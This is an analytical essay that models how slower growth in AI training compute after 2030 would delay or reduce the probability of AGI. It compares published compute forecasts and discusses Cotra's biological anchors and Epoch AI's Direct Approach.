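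Gigawatts measure electric power, and newer chips do more calculations with the same power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power grew twofold, so performance per watt grew 1.25-fold. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold while its power tripled, so its compute per watt grew about 1.33-fold. If such gains continue, 1.25-fold growth in power means 1.56- to 1.67-fold growth in compute. Treating 1.25 as the growth rate for FLOP would overstate the slowdown by half.

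In April 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that global AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 puts it at 30 gigawatts in early 2026, so if "by 2030" means the end of that year, the forecast requires power to grow 1.7-fold a year and compute a little over twofold. Europe 2031 reports that a forthcoming forecast from the project will show slower growth.

Todd expects progress to take 1.5 to 2.5 times as long once chip production is the binding limit. If the growth of total compute slowed by the same factor, it would fall from threefold a year to between 1.55- and 2.1-fold.

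AI companies' plans reach only a few years ahead. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and it forecasts internally that it will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. Its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

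The growth column gives compute in FLOP, so the forecasts in gigawatts or dollars appear after the conversions above.

| Forecast | Period | Growth in compute a year | OOMs a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan (reported 2026) | to end of 2027 | 3.3x | 0.52 | 12 GW by the end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (April 2025) | 2026–2030 | 2.1x to 2.3x | 0.33 to 0.36 | 435 GW by 2030 |
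| Edelman and Ho (2025) | 2025–2035 | 2.0x to 2.1x | 0.30 to 0.32 | a year's extra lead time per tenfold |
| Todd (October 2026) | once chips are the limit | 1.55x to 2.1x | 0.19 to 0.32 | progress takes 1.5 to 2.5 times as long |
| Europe 2031 (2026) | in 2031 | 1.56x to 1.67x | 0.19 to 0.22 | shortage of chipmaking machines |
| romeo (2025) | 2028–2045 | 1.56x | 0.19 | output grows 1.3x, efficiency 1.2x |
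| Nesov, after the exchange (2025) | 2028–2045 | 1.55x | 0.19 | investment grows 1.1x |
| Nesov, original post (2025) | 2028–2050 | 1.4x | 0.15 | investment stops growing |

The forecasts for the 2030s run from 0.15 to 0.32 OOM a year, a quarter to a half of the 0.60 OOM that fourfold growth adds. If the compute requirement has a flat distribution, the yearly probability of AGI would fall by half to three-quarters. Several forecasts are close to 1.55-fold growth a year, but they are not fully independent. Europe 2031 draws heavily on the AI Futures Project, romeo worked on the project's scenario, and Todd relies partly on Edelman and Ho.

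### What a hard stall would take

None of these forecasters treats a hard stall as the central case. Nesov comes closest, but he expects growth to resume after a slump in the early 2030s.

Slower growth in spending would not easily stall compute growth on its own, because chips stay in use for years. Suppose sales and the stock have both been growing 2.5-fold a year, and sales then freeze, with no improvement in chips. The last year's chips make up 60% of the stock, so another year of equal sales makes the stock 1.6 times as large, and the next two years add 38% and 27%. After five years the stock has quadrupled, or somewhat less if many old chips have failed. Epoch AI makes the same point in general terms and sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. The stock would stop growing only if sales fell to the level needed to replace worn-out chips.

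A financial crash could stall compute growth for a year or two. The cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on capital investment, so they would have to cut quickly if lenders and shareholders lost confidence. But a crash would also leave behind cheap data centres, which their buyers could use for training.

A war over Taiwan would be more severe. TSMC makes the leading AI chips mostly on the island, and a replacement factory takes years to build, so sales of new chips could fall to a small fraction of their earlier level and stay there. Training compute could still rise for a while. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 15–20% of the world's compute, a single developer or government that gathered all of it could have five to seven times their combined total, equal to about one to one and a half years of fourfold annual growth. After that, training compute would stall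 until factories elsewhere caught up.

Governments could also deliberately stop growth in training compute. A binding agreement might cap the size of training runs while chip production continued to add to the total stock of compute. In a discussion of verification methods, romeo considers schemes in which inspectors let data centres run approved models but limit the network links needed for training. Of five ways governments and companies might handle advanced AI, romeo gave only about a 5% chance to the one with a strong international agreement.

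Forecasters who accept these risks should add them to a taper as a separate scenario with its own probability. A small chance of a stall lowers the yearly probability of AGI only a little. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a stall in 2031 and a 90% chance of 1.55-fold growth, expected growth that year is 0.17 orders of magnitude instead of 0.19, and the yearly probability on the flat distribution falls by another tenth.

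### Could AI revenue pay for faster growth?

Compute could also grow faster than the taper implies. AI companies' revenue has been growing faster than their compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the frontier companies' combined revenue kept tripling each year from the $100 billion a year that Todd reports, it would pass $2.5 trillion in three years, which would make Nesov's $770 billion training system affordable.

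That may not be enough to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers can't raise their share of the world's compute, they need total capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even exact doubling means $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of world output. Epoch estimates that chips become only about 30% more cost-effective a year, so fourfold growth in new compute requires spending to triple each year, reaching $27 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of world output. Epoch concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

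Doubling compute every year would cost far less. If compute per dollar improves 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, spending would have to rise 43–54% a year, reaching $2.9–3.7 trillion in 2030. Revenue in the trillions could pay for that, so strong revenue would plausibly raise compute growth in the early 2030s from about 1.55-fold to twofold a year. But by 2035 the same path would cost at least $17 trillion a year, and it too depends on the world economy growing much faster than it does now.

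Money also takes time to turn into chips. Epoch AI's summary of *AI 2030*, its study commissioned by Google DeepMind, describes the obstacles to scaling up to 2030 as "likely to be surmountable". But if a new factory takes four to five years, a company that commits the money in 2029 gets its chips in 2033 or 2034. Edelman and Ho say robots and AI-designed projects might shorten the wait, but they call this very speculative.

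Revenue also does the most to sustain compute growth in the futures that matter least for the predicted drop. Nesov estimates that a product mildly useful to everyone earns a technology giant about $100 billion a year, and that to earn much more, AI would have to take over part of the world's paid work, which is worth tens of trillions. AI that good may be close to AGI. The yearly probability for 2031 counts only futures in which AGI has not arrived by then, and in those futures AI is more likely to have earned less than its investors hoped. Compute growth should therefore be slower in them than in an average future. How much slower depends on whether AI can earn trillions while still failing at many of the tasks people do. Coding assistants have already earned billions despite such failures, so strong revenue without AGI is quite possible.

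## How much probability moves later, and how much is lost?

Slower compute growth may delay the probability of AGI that it removes from the early 2030s, rather than eliminate it. As long as compute keeps growing, developers still reach the same amounts of compute later, and the chance of AGI that a forecaster assigns to those amounts moves later with them. The delay may be a few years or a few decades, depending on the rate at which compute growth settles and how much more compute AGI requires.

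### Stretching time

Suppose the annual growth rate of compute changes once, at the end of 2030, and then stays constant. Let k be the factor by which the OOMs added each year fall. Going from fourfold to twofold annual growth gives k = 2, and going from fourfold to 1.3-fold gives k = 0.602 ÷ 0.114 = 5.3. If developers would have reached some amount of compute T years after the change, they now reach it after k × T years. If AGI needs an amount they would have reached in mid-2033, two and a half years after the change, twofold growth moves AGI to the end of 2035, and 1.3-fold growth moves it to early 2044.

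The same rule applies to a whole forecast. Let G(T) be the probability that AGI arrives within T years of the change if growth continues at the old rate. At the new rate,

probability of arrival within T years = G(T ÷ k)

G still rises to the same final value, so no probability is lost. The probability is spread over k times as many years, with less in each year. This is true for any belief about the compute requirement, flat or not, provided that compute is the only thing that matters and keeps growing at the new rate throughout that longer period.

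Stretching also widens a forecast. In the worked example, with 10 percentage points on each of the ten OOMs above the 2030 frontier, the middle half of the probability spans about 8 years if compute grows fourfold a year, 17 years at twofold growth and 44 years at 1.3-fold growth. The AI Futures Project described this effect in its own forecasts when a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the team's uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. The team replied that it should on average, but that they might become less confident if the date seemed to move further away, partly because compute and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years and the uncertainty gets "smeared out over more years".

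Nesov's estimate that a repeat of the 2022–2028 scale-up would take 22 years means stretching by a factor k of nearly 4. Todd estimates in 80,000 Hours that two years of progress could take three to five if compute grows about 50% a year. He thinks they might take five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically. From compute alone, a slowdown to 50% growth a year would stretch two years into 5.4 if compute had been growing threefold a year, and into 6.8 if it had been growing fourfold. The worked example, which counts only compute, therefore matches the slower of Todd's two cases.

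### Six paths from 2031

Six paths cover the main possibilities for compute growth. Compute could keep growing fourfold a year or stop growing at the end of 2030. Growth could also drop immediately to twofold or 1.3-fold a year, or taper to either rate over five years, with the orders of magnitude added each year falling in equal steps until 2035.

Here is the taper to twofold growth, year by year. All probabilities are conditional on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2030.

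| Year | Growth in compute | OOMs added | Yearly probability | Total by year's end | Total if fourfold growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 3.5x | 0.54 | 5.4 points | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 2032 | 3.0x | 0.48 | 4.8 points | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| 2033 | 2.6x | 0.42 | 4.2 points | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| 2034 | 2.3x | 0.36 | 3.6 points | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| 2035 | 2.0x | 0.30 | 3.0 points | 21.1 | 30.1 |
| 2036 to 2040, each year | 2.0x | 0.30 | 3.0 points | 36.1 by 2040 | 60.2 by 2040 |

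This taper reaches 36 points by the end of 2040, a total that fourfold growth would reach by the end of 2036. The taper is therefore four years behind after a decade, and the gap keeps growing by half a year every year.

| Path | Yearly probability in 2031 | Yearly probability in 2035 | Total by 2040 | Total by 2050 | Total reaches 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth continues | 6.0 | 6.0 | 60 | 100 | end of 2040 |
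| Hard stall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Immediate drop to 2x | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 | 60 | end of 2050 |
| Immediate drop to 1.3x | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 23 | 2083 |
| Five-year taper to 2x | 5.4 | 3.0 | 36 | 66 | end of 2048 |
| Five-year taper to 1.3x | 5.0 | 1.1 | 21 | 33 | 2075 |

At fourfold growth, developers cross all ten OOMs by 2047, so the total reaches 100 and stays there. A forecaster in 2026 who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2031 should multiply every figure by 0.6. The 2040 totals then become 36 points for fourfold growth, 22 for the taper to twofold growth and 13 for the taper to 1.3-fold growth.

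The final growth rate matters more than how gradually growth slows. Tapering to twofold growth instead of dropping to it immediately adds 6 percentage points to the probability of AGI by 2040, while settling at twofold growth instead of 1.3-fold adds 15 to 19. With a taper to 1.3-fold growth, 15 of the 21 points come before the end of 2035, while the growth rate is still falling. After that, the probability rises by about one point a year.

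### What "only delayed" means

Fourfold growth would deliver 60 points of probability by the end of 2040. After the taper to twofold growth, 36 of them arrive by then and the other 24 arrive by the end of 2048. The average delay over all 60 points is a little more than three years. People who expect AGI in the 2030s would have to plan for the 2040s as well, but "only delayed" is a fair description of this path because most of the companies and governments now dealing with AI would still be dealing with it.

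After the taper to 1.3-fold growth, 21 of the 60 points arrive by 2040, another 11 by 2050, and the remaining 28 gradually until 2075. The average delay is about 14 years. After the taper to twofold growth, the last of the 60 points arrives in 2048. For most decisions that people make today, probability that arrives in the 2060s can be treated as lost.

A long delay also leaves more time for something to stop compute growth. Compute per dollar has improved for about six decades, so four more decades of growth are possible, but a war, a lasting ban on large training runs or a physical limit on chips could end it. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance that growth ends permanently. Of the 60 points, about 3 would then be lost at fourfold growth, 5 after the taper to twofold growth and 10 after the taper to 1.3-fold growth. Under almost any such risk, a slower path loses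 some of the probability that it seems only to postpone.

### A taper with no floor

The stretching argument needs growth to level off at some rate above zero. Suppose instead that the OOMs added each year keep shrinking, by 30% a year. Developers add 0.42 OOM in 2031, 0.30 in 2032, 0.21 in 2033 and so on. Compute grows every year, but all the additions together come to a finite total:

0.602 × 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 1.4 OOMs

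The largest training run would never use more than about 25 times the compute of the largest run in 2030. Compute growth alone would contribute only 14 of the 100 percentage points of probability, nearly all of them by 2040.

By 2040 this path has added 14 points of probability, compared with 11 from an immediate drop to 1.3-fold growth, which doesn't overtake it until 2043. A few years of data from the early 2030s could therefore make this path look like the better one, even though it eventually loses most of the probability.

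Less probability is lost if the yearly additions shrink more slowly. If they shrink by 10% a year, they total 5.4 OOMs, and 46 of the 100 points of probability are lost. If they shrink by less than about 6% a year, developers eventually cross all ten OOMs.

The 30% is not far from a published forecast. Europe 2031 expects a slowdown by 2031 that, measured in gigawatts, works out to a fall of about 22% a year in the OOMs added. If that decline continued after 2031, which Europe 2031 doesn't project, the power available for AI would never reach much more than double its 2031 level. Even then, gains in chips' calculations per watt at their recent pace would add 0.10 to 0.12 OOM of compute a year, which is close to the 1.3-fold path.

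Chip efficiency is therefore the most likely floor under compute growth. If it keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, compute growth slows to about 1.3-fold at worst, and the probability is delayed by decades rather than lost. If efficiency gains also fade, as Todd suggested they might once chip buyers stop increasing their spending, compute growth has no floor and much of the probability is lost.

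Compute growth can also slow forever without any probability being lost. In a simplified version of Edelman and Ho's lead-time forecast for Epoch AI, the first tenfold increase after 2030 takes 2.7 years, instead of the 1.7 it takes at fourfold growth a year, and each later one takes a year longer than the one before. The growth rate falls towards zero, but each tenfold increase still takes a finite time. On this path, 28 of the 100 points of probability arrive by 2040, 45 by 2050 and all 100 by 2102.

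Constant production gives a worse result. If developers added the same number of FLOP to their largest training run every year as they did in 2030, the next tenfold increase would take 12 years and the one after that another 120. Every tenfold increase would eventually arrive in theory, but the forecaster could count on only about 10 percentage points of probability.

### How sudden the decline is

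If compute growth drops immediately, the yearly probability of AGI falls to its new level from one year to the next. If growth tapers over five years, the probability falls by about 0.6 points a year when growth slows to twofold and by about 1 point a year when it slows to 1.3-fold. The decline in the twofold case is too gradual to say that the probability "craters", and even the steeper taper leaves 2032 with two-thirds of its old probability.

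Between 2031 and 2034, the taper also adds 6 points more probability than an immediate drop if growth slows to twofold, and nearly 10 points more if it slows to 1.3-fold. As a result, cumulative probability stays two years ahead of the immediate drop with the taper to twofold growth, and more than eight years ahead with the taper to 1.3-fold growth, because at 1.3-fold growth it takes that long to accumulate 10 points.

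A gradual slowdown in compute growth changes the yearly probability of AGI only in the years before 2035. From 2035 on, the yearly probability settles at the same level as if growth had dropped at once.

In the taper to twofold growth, the conditional yearly probability falls from 5.4% in 2031 to 3.7% in 2035, then rises to 4.5% by 2040 as developers rule out more of the range. Around 2045 it reaches 6.0%, the 2031 figure for fourfold growth.

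Even an immediate drop in compute growth might produce a gradual decline in the yearly probability, because developers need time to make use of new computers. If the yearly probability depends equally on the OOMs added in that year and in each of the two years before, an immediate drop to twofold growth would leave it at about 5 points in 2031, 4 in 2032 and 3 in 2033. A hard stall would still leave about 4 points in 2031 and 2 in 2032. With this kind of lag, it would be hard to tell from the first two or three yearly figures whether compute growth dropped or tapered.

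### Does a twofold slowdown delay AGI by only a year?

People who expect AGI soon sometimes argue that a slowdown would hardly matter, because halving the pace of progress would delay AGI by only about a year. The stretching rule shows when this is true. If AGI would have arrived T years after the slowdown began, the delay is

delay = (k − 1) × T

With k = 2, the delay equals T. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 and thinks progress halves its pace at the start of 2028 should expect it about a year later, in 2030. But someone who expected AGI ten years after the start of the slowdown should push that date back ten years. The one-year delay therefore holds only if the requirement lies about one year's growth, or 0.6 OOM, past the point where the slowdown begins.

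The table shows the delay in years, compared with continued fourfold growth, for requirements at different distances above the 2030 frontier.

| Distance of the requirement above the 2030 frontier | Arrival at 4x growth | Delay: immediate 2x | Delay: taper to 2x | Delay: immediate 1.3x | Delay: taper to 1.3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 OOM | end of 2031 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 OOM | 2032 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
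| 2 OOMs | 2034 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 14 | 5.7 |
| 5 OOMs | 2039 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 36 | 27 |

The claim is easier to defend if compute growth tapers gradually. If the compute needed for AGI is within 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of the 2030 frontier, a five-year taper to either of the two final rates delays AGI by less than eight months, because developers reach the requirement before most of the slowdown happens. The final rate starts to matter at 2 OOMs, and at 5 OOMs a taper to twofold growth delays AGI by more than six years.

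In the worked example, the delay is a year or less for only 6 of the 100 points after an immediate drop to twofold growth, 18 points after the taper to twofold growth, and about 12 after the taper to 1.3-fold growth. So a forecaster can say that a slowdown delays AGI by only a year if they think the AI systems of 2030 will be nearly good enough, but not if their distribution is flat. Todd's medium scenario in 80,000 Hours is an example of the first view. If AI is already close when progress slows, he still expects AI that can automate coding by the early 2030s.

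*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also finds longer delays for more distant milestones, which it measures by time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete. It uses OpenAI's internal forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. At a 50% success rate, models reach a one-week horizon two years later than on the old trend, and a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the one-month horizon comes seven years later. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that success rate well after they reach 50%, so more of the progress toward it falls in the years of slow growth.

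Those delays assume that each OOM of compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. The paper tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training methods stay the same while the compute varies over about four OOMs. A straight line fits the results fairly well, but the trend flattens somewhat among the largest models. Part of the flattening may be because Llama's developers used the same training text for models of every size. If the rest is real, each further OOM lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor, so the milestones require more compute and the slowdown delays them more. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. The evidence for the flattening is weak, since it comes from only two model families.

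Faster progress has since brought some of these milestones closer. The paper's November 2025 forecast starts from a trend of the time horizon doubling every seven months. Todd reports in 80,000 Hours that, as of September 2026, models complete three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it has since 2024, models will reach month-long tasks in 2028. OpenAI's forecasts have compute growth starting to slow at about that time, so the seven-year delay could shrink to very little. But METR measures the time horizon on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and an AI that can do a month of such work may still be far from doing almost all cognitive tasks. If closing that gap takes several OOMs of compute, the long delays still apply to AGI.

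## Does the answer depend on beliefs about the compute requirement?

The drops calculated so far assume a flat distribution over the compute requirement, but published estimates have a peak. If the peak is well above the 2030 frontier, the probability density rises as compute grows, which offsets some or all of the slowdown. If the frontier has already passed the peak by then, the yearly probability falls more than compute growth does.

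### Biological anchors

The best-known distribution comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. She treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence and asked how much computation had "trained" it. Because that question has several reasonable answers, she used six, called biological anchors. Each gives a distribution over the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

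Four of the anchors assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, meaning the thinking a person does in a second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain. The compute requirement is then a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra calls the middle term the effective horizon length. It is short if a model can learn mostly by predicting the next word, and long if it has to practise a skill for months before anyone can tell how well it did. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizon hypotheses. The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but its model is compact enough to need far fewer data points.

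| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | the brain's computation while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a typical data point lasts about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | a model as compact as the human genome, with a long horizon | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a typical data point lasts about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
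| Long horizon | a typical data point lasts about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | all the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because AI needs many more examples than a person to learn the same skill. She thought 25% would be defensible for the last row but could not see how anyone would defend 50%, since AI had already matched some animal abilities with far less compute than evolution used. If the hypotheses did not overlap, the distribution would reach 50% halfway through the medium-horizon anchor, near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

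The medians alone span 13 OOMs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a critical review, puts the full range at about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP and says that every anchor relies on the same fairly narrow estimate of how much the brain computes. An error in that estimate would shift most of the distribution. Later models are not much of a check, because they use the same approach. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's AI takeoff model and Epoch's economic model GATE both use Cotra's method to set the requirement. *GATE* (2025) takes 10^36.5 FLOP as a rough central estimate, with a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

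### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (Barnett and Besiroglu 2023, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*) estimates, without using biology, how much compute a language model needs before an expert can no longer tell its writing from a person's. It assumes that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert.

The calculation starts from a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (its average error in guessing the next token, a word or part of a word) from the model's size and the amount of training data. Loss cannot fall below a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The gap between the loss and that floor equals the evidence that each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. If the gap is 0.01 in natural-log units, a judge who wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.76 units on average, or 176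 tokens. Epoch's median guess is that people need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so a human expert would need about 9,300. An average scientific paper has about 5,600, so this model could write a whole paper without the expert noticing.

With Epoch's central parameters, the gap is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154, so fooling the expert for ten times as long takes about 6.5 more OOMs of compute. This is why the Direct Approach gives a wide distribution. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues to estimate the judge's slowness and the length of text required, and both estimates are uncertain by more than a factor of ten. These ranges imply a standard deviation of about 7 OOMs in the compute requirement, around a median near 10³⁵ FLOP.

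That median is a soft upper bound, because AI could transform science without imitating scientists this well. Epoch AI corrected for this by moving every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a log scale, so that 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². The size of this correction is also a judgment. In a 2024 review, the research group Convergence Analysis found that changing the two guesses in ways that did not seem wildly implausible could make Epoch's median date a few decades later. It also reported that Epoch found inconsistencies in the published data when trying to replicate the scaling law behind the method.

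### Where the frontier falls, and what Cotra got wrong

If training compute has grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest runs now use about 3 × 10²⁷. That is less than the median of every anchor. But Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, and algorithms now need less compute for the same result. At Todd's rate of threefold improvement a year, today's runs are equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the median of the lifetime anchor and just below that of the short-horizon one. Roughly an eighth of Cotra's distribution lies below that amount.

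If both rates hold until the end of 2030, the largest training run will use 10³⁰ FLOP, equivalent to about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is slightly above the middle of Cotra's distribution. The Direct Approach measures compute relative to 2023 algorithms, so the same run would count as about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, between the corrected and uncorrected medians. On both estimates, compute growth would slow around when developers reach the range where the requirement is most likely to lie.

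Cotra expected them to get there much later, with a median date around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander examines what went wrong. The forecast was close on spending and chip prices. The big error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve about 30% a year but which improved about 200% a year by Epoch's figures. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 OOMs), when it actually grew 10.7-fold (1.03 OOMs). Over ten years the difference comes to almost 5 OOMs.

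She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimise directly for a task that no system has yet done. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching an old classifier is an easy task. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

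Alexander also found that the choice of anchors hardly changes the median date, because the high and low anchors cancel out. A model with only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. This doesn't show that the choice hardly changes the yearly probability after 2030. Once developers have passed the low anchors without building AGI, those anchors no longer balance the high ones, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors hold much of the remaining probability.

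### From a flat distribution to a bell curve

A slowdown leaves the yearly probability unchanged only if the probability per OOM rises by the same factor as growth falls. If growth halves, for example, the probability per OOM has to double.

A bell curve is densest at its mean. At z standard deviations below the mean, the density is lower by a factor of e^(z²/2), which equals 2 when z = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18. So rising density can fully offset a halving of growth only if the frontier is at least 1.18 standard deviations below the mean when growth slows. If it is exactly 1.18 below, the offset is complete only when the frontier reaches the mean. The table assumes a standard deviation of 3 OOMs.

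| Growth slows from 4x to | Density must rise by a factor of | Climb to the mean, in standard deviations | Climb in OOMs | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.0 | 1.18 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 1.55x | 3.2 | 1.52 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 1.3x | 5.3 | 1.83 | 5.5 | 48 |

Slower growth requires a larger rise in density and makes developers take longer to reach it. The time needed to cancel a slowdown also depends on the width of the curve. It halves with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. With the standard deviation of 7 OOMs that the Direct Approach had before Epoch's correction, cancelling a fall to twofold growth takes 27 years.

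If a forecaster places the mean compute requirement further above the frontier, the yearly probability returns to its old level sooner, but that level was low. For example, if the mean lies 2 standard deviations above the 2030 frontier, the density doubles within four years at twofold growth, which restores a yearly probability of only about 1%.

A taper helps reduce the drop because the density rises while growth is still falling. The next table uses the five-year taper to twofold growth and a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. It shows the yearly probabilities a forecaster would give in late 2026, after ruling out compute requirements below today's frontier.

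| Mean of the bell curve | Yearly probability in 2030 | In 2035 | Change | Conditional yearly probability in 2030 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 OOMs above the 2030 frontier | 3.6 points | 3.6 points | about none | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| At the 2030 frontier | 9.9 points | 4.0 points | −59% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| 3 OOMs below the 2030 frontier | 12.1 points | 2.3 points | −81% | 25% | 19% |

In the top row, the yearly probability with the slowdown rises from 3.6 points in 2030 to 4.3 in 2032 and 2033, then returns to 3.6 by 2035. The slowdown still lowers the 2035 figure, which would have been 7.9 points with continued fourfold growth. But "the yearly probability craters" would be a poor description of this row, because the probability does not fall below its 2030 level by 2035.

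In the other two rows, the drop is larger because of the shape of the curve. The same taper lowers the yearly probability by 50% under a flat distribution, 59% if developers reach the curve's peak in 2030, and 81% if they passed it around now. The last case resembles the reasoning behind "this decade or bust". Someone who expects AGI to need about as much compute as developers have today would put most of the probability before growth slows, and would predict a steep decline even without a slowdown.

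Neither published distribution is much like the top row, because the 2030 frontier falls near the middle of both. Cotra's probability declines slowly above that point. Her long-horizon anchor, which has 15% of the weight, is centred about 3 OOMs higher, and her evolution anchor, which has 10%, is centred another 3 OOMs beyond that. Under her distribution, the drop should be only somewhat larger than in the flat example.

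### Reaching 2030 without AGI

The drops are much smaller in the conditional columns. When developers reach the mean of the bell curve without AGI, the forecaster rules out the lower half and doubles the probability of everything above it. Most of the remaining probability lies within a few OOMs of the mean because a bell curve has thin tails. The conditional yearly probability therefore falls only from 13.7% to 11.8%, even though growth has halved.

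This depends on the forecaster being sure that the compute requirement lies within the bell curve. Suppose that in 2026 the forecaster had put 20% on AGI needing vastly more compute, or something other than compute. Each year without AGI makes that possibility more likely, so the yearly probability of AGI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, falls from about 10% in 2030 to 7% in 2035. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the forecaster should put almost 50% on that possibility.

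Cutting the distribution off exactly at the frontier is also too crude. Barnett and Besiroglu object that the density then jumps from zero to its full value at one point, whereas most people who saw a run of 10²⁵ FLOP fall far short of transformative AI would doubt that slightly more compute would be enough. Cotra instead ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the compute DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and restored the probability gradually up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the other anchors.

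With the same treatment in 2030, a slowdown would reduce the yearly probability by a larger proportion for several years. Suppose that in the flat ten-OOM example the density is zero at the 2030 frontier and rises in a straight line to its full value 4 OOMs higher. With fourfold growth, the yearly probability is 0.6% in 2031 and 5.1% in 2035. With an immediate drop to twofold growth, it is 0.1% and 1.3%, a quarter as much, because developers add half as many OOMs a year and the density they reach is also half as high.

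Four orders of magnitude is probably too wide a margin for 2030. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and Cotra argued that companies would have spent far more if they had expected large profits. Companies in 2030 will be spending nearly as much as they can, so the absence of AGI then will be weaker evidence that a run 10,000 times larger would fail to produce it, because nobody could have afforded such a run.

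AI's capabilities by then will matter more than the absence of AGI. If the systems of 2030 handle month-long projects and fail only at a few kinds of work, the forecaster should shift probability toward compute requirements closer to the frontier. If each new order of magnitude of compute has brought smaller gains than the one before, the forecaster should shift probability toward requirements further away.

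### When growth and the requirement depend on each other

All these calculations use a growth rate and a distribution over the compute requirement that were chosen separately. The two are probably linked, because AI close to AGI would bring in money for more chips, while investors would cut spending on AI that disappoints.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the near world, each order of magnitude of compute adds 20 percentage points to the probability of AGI, and compute grows fourfold a year. In the far world, each order of magnitude adds 5 points, and compute grows 1.3-fold a year.

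| | Points per OOM | OOMs a year | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near world | 20 | 0.60 | 12.0% |
| Far world | 5 | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| Average of the two worlds | | | 6.3% |
| Treating them as independent | 12.5 | 0.36 | 4.5% |

Multiplying the average density by the average growth rate gives 4.5%. The correct average is 6.3%, because compute grows fast in the world where each OOM adds the most probability of AGI. A forecast made before anyone knows how fast compute will grow is therefore too low if it ignores the link between growth and density.

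Once growth slows, ignoring the link makes the estimated yearly probability too high instead of too low. Someone who sees 1.3-fold growth can infer that this is the far world, where the yearly probability is 0.6%, while someone who ignores the link keeps 12.5 percentage points per OOM and gets 1.4%. Going from fourfold to 1.3-fold growth cuts the yearly probability by 81% if growth and the compute requirement are independent, and by 95% if they are linked this tightly. The drop is larger when they are linked because the slowdown reduces the OOMs added each year and is also evidence that each OOM adds less probability.

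A real slowdown would be weaker evidence. If slow growth has an 80% chance in the far world and a 20% chance in the near one, seeing it raises the probability of the far world from 50% to 80%. Each OOM of compute then adds 8 percentage points to the probability of AGI, and the yearly probability of AGI is 0.9%.

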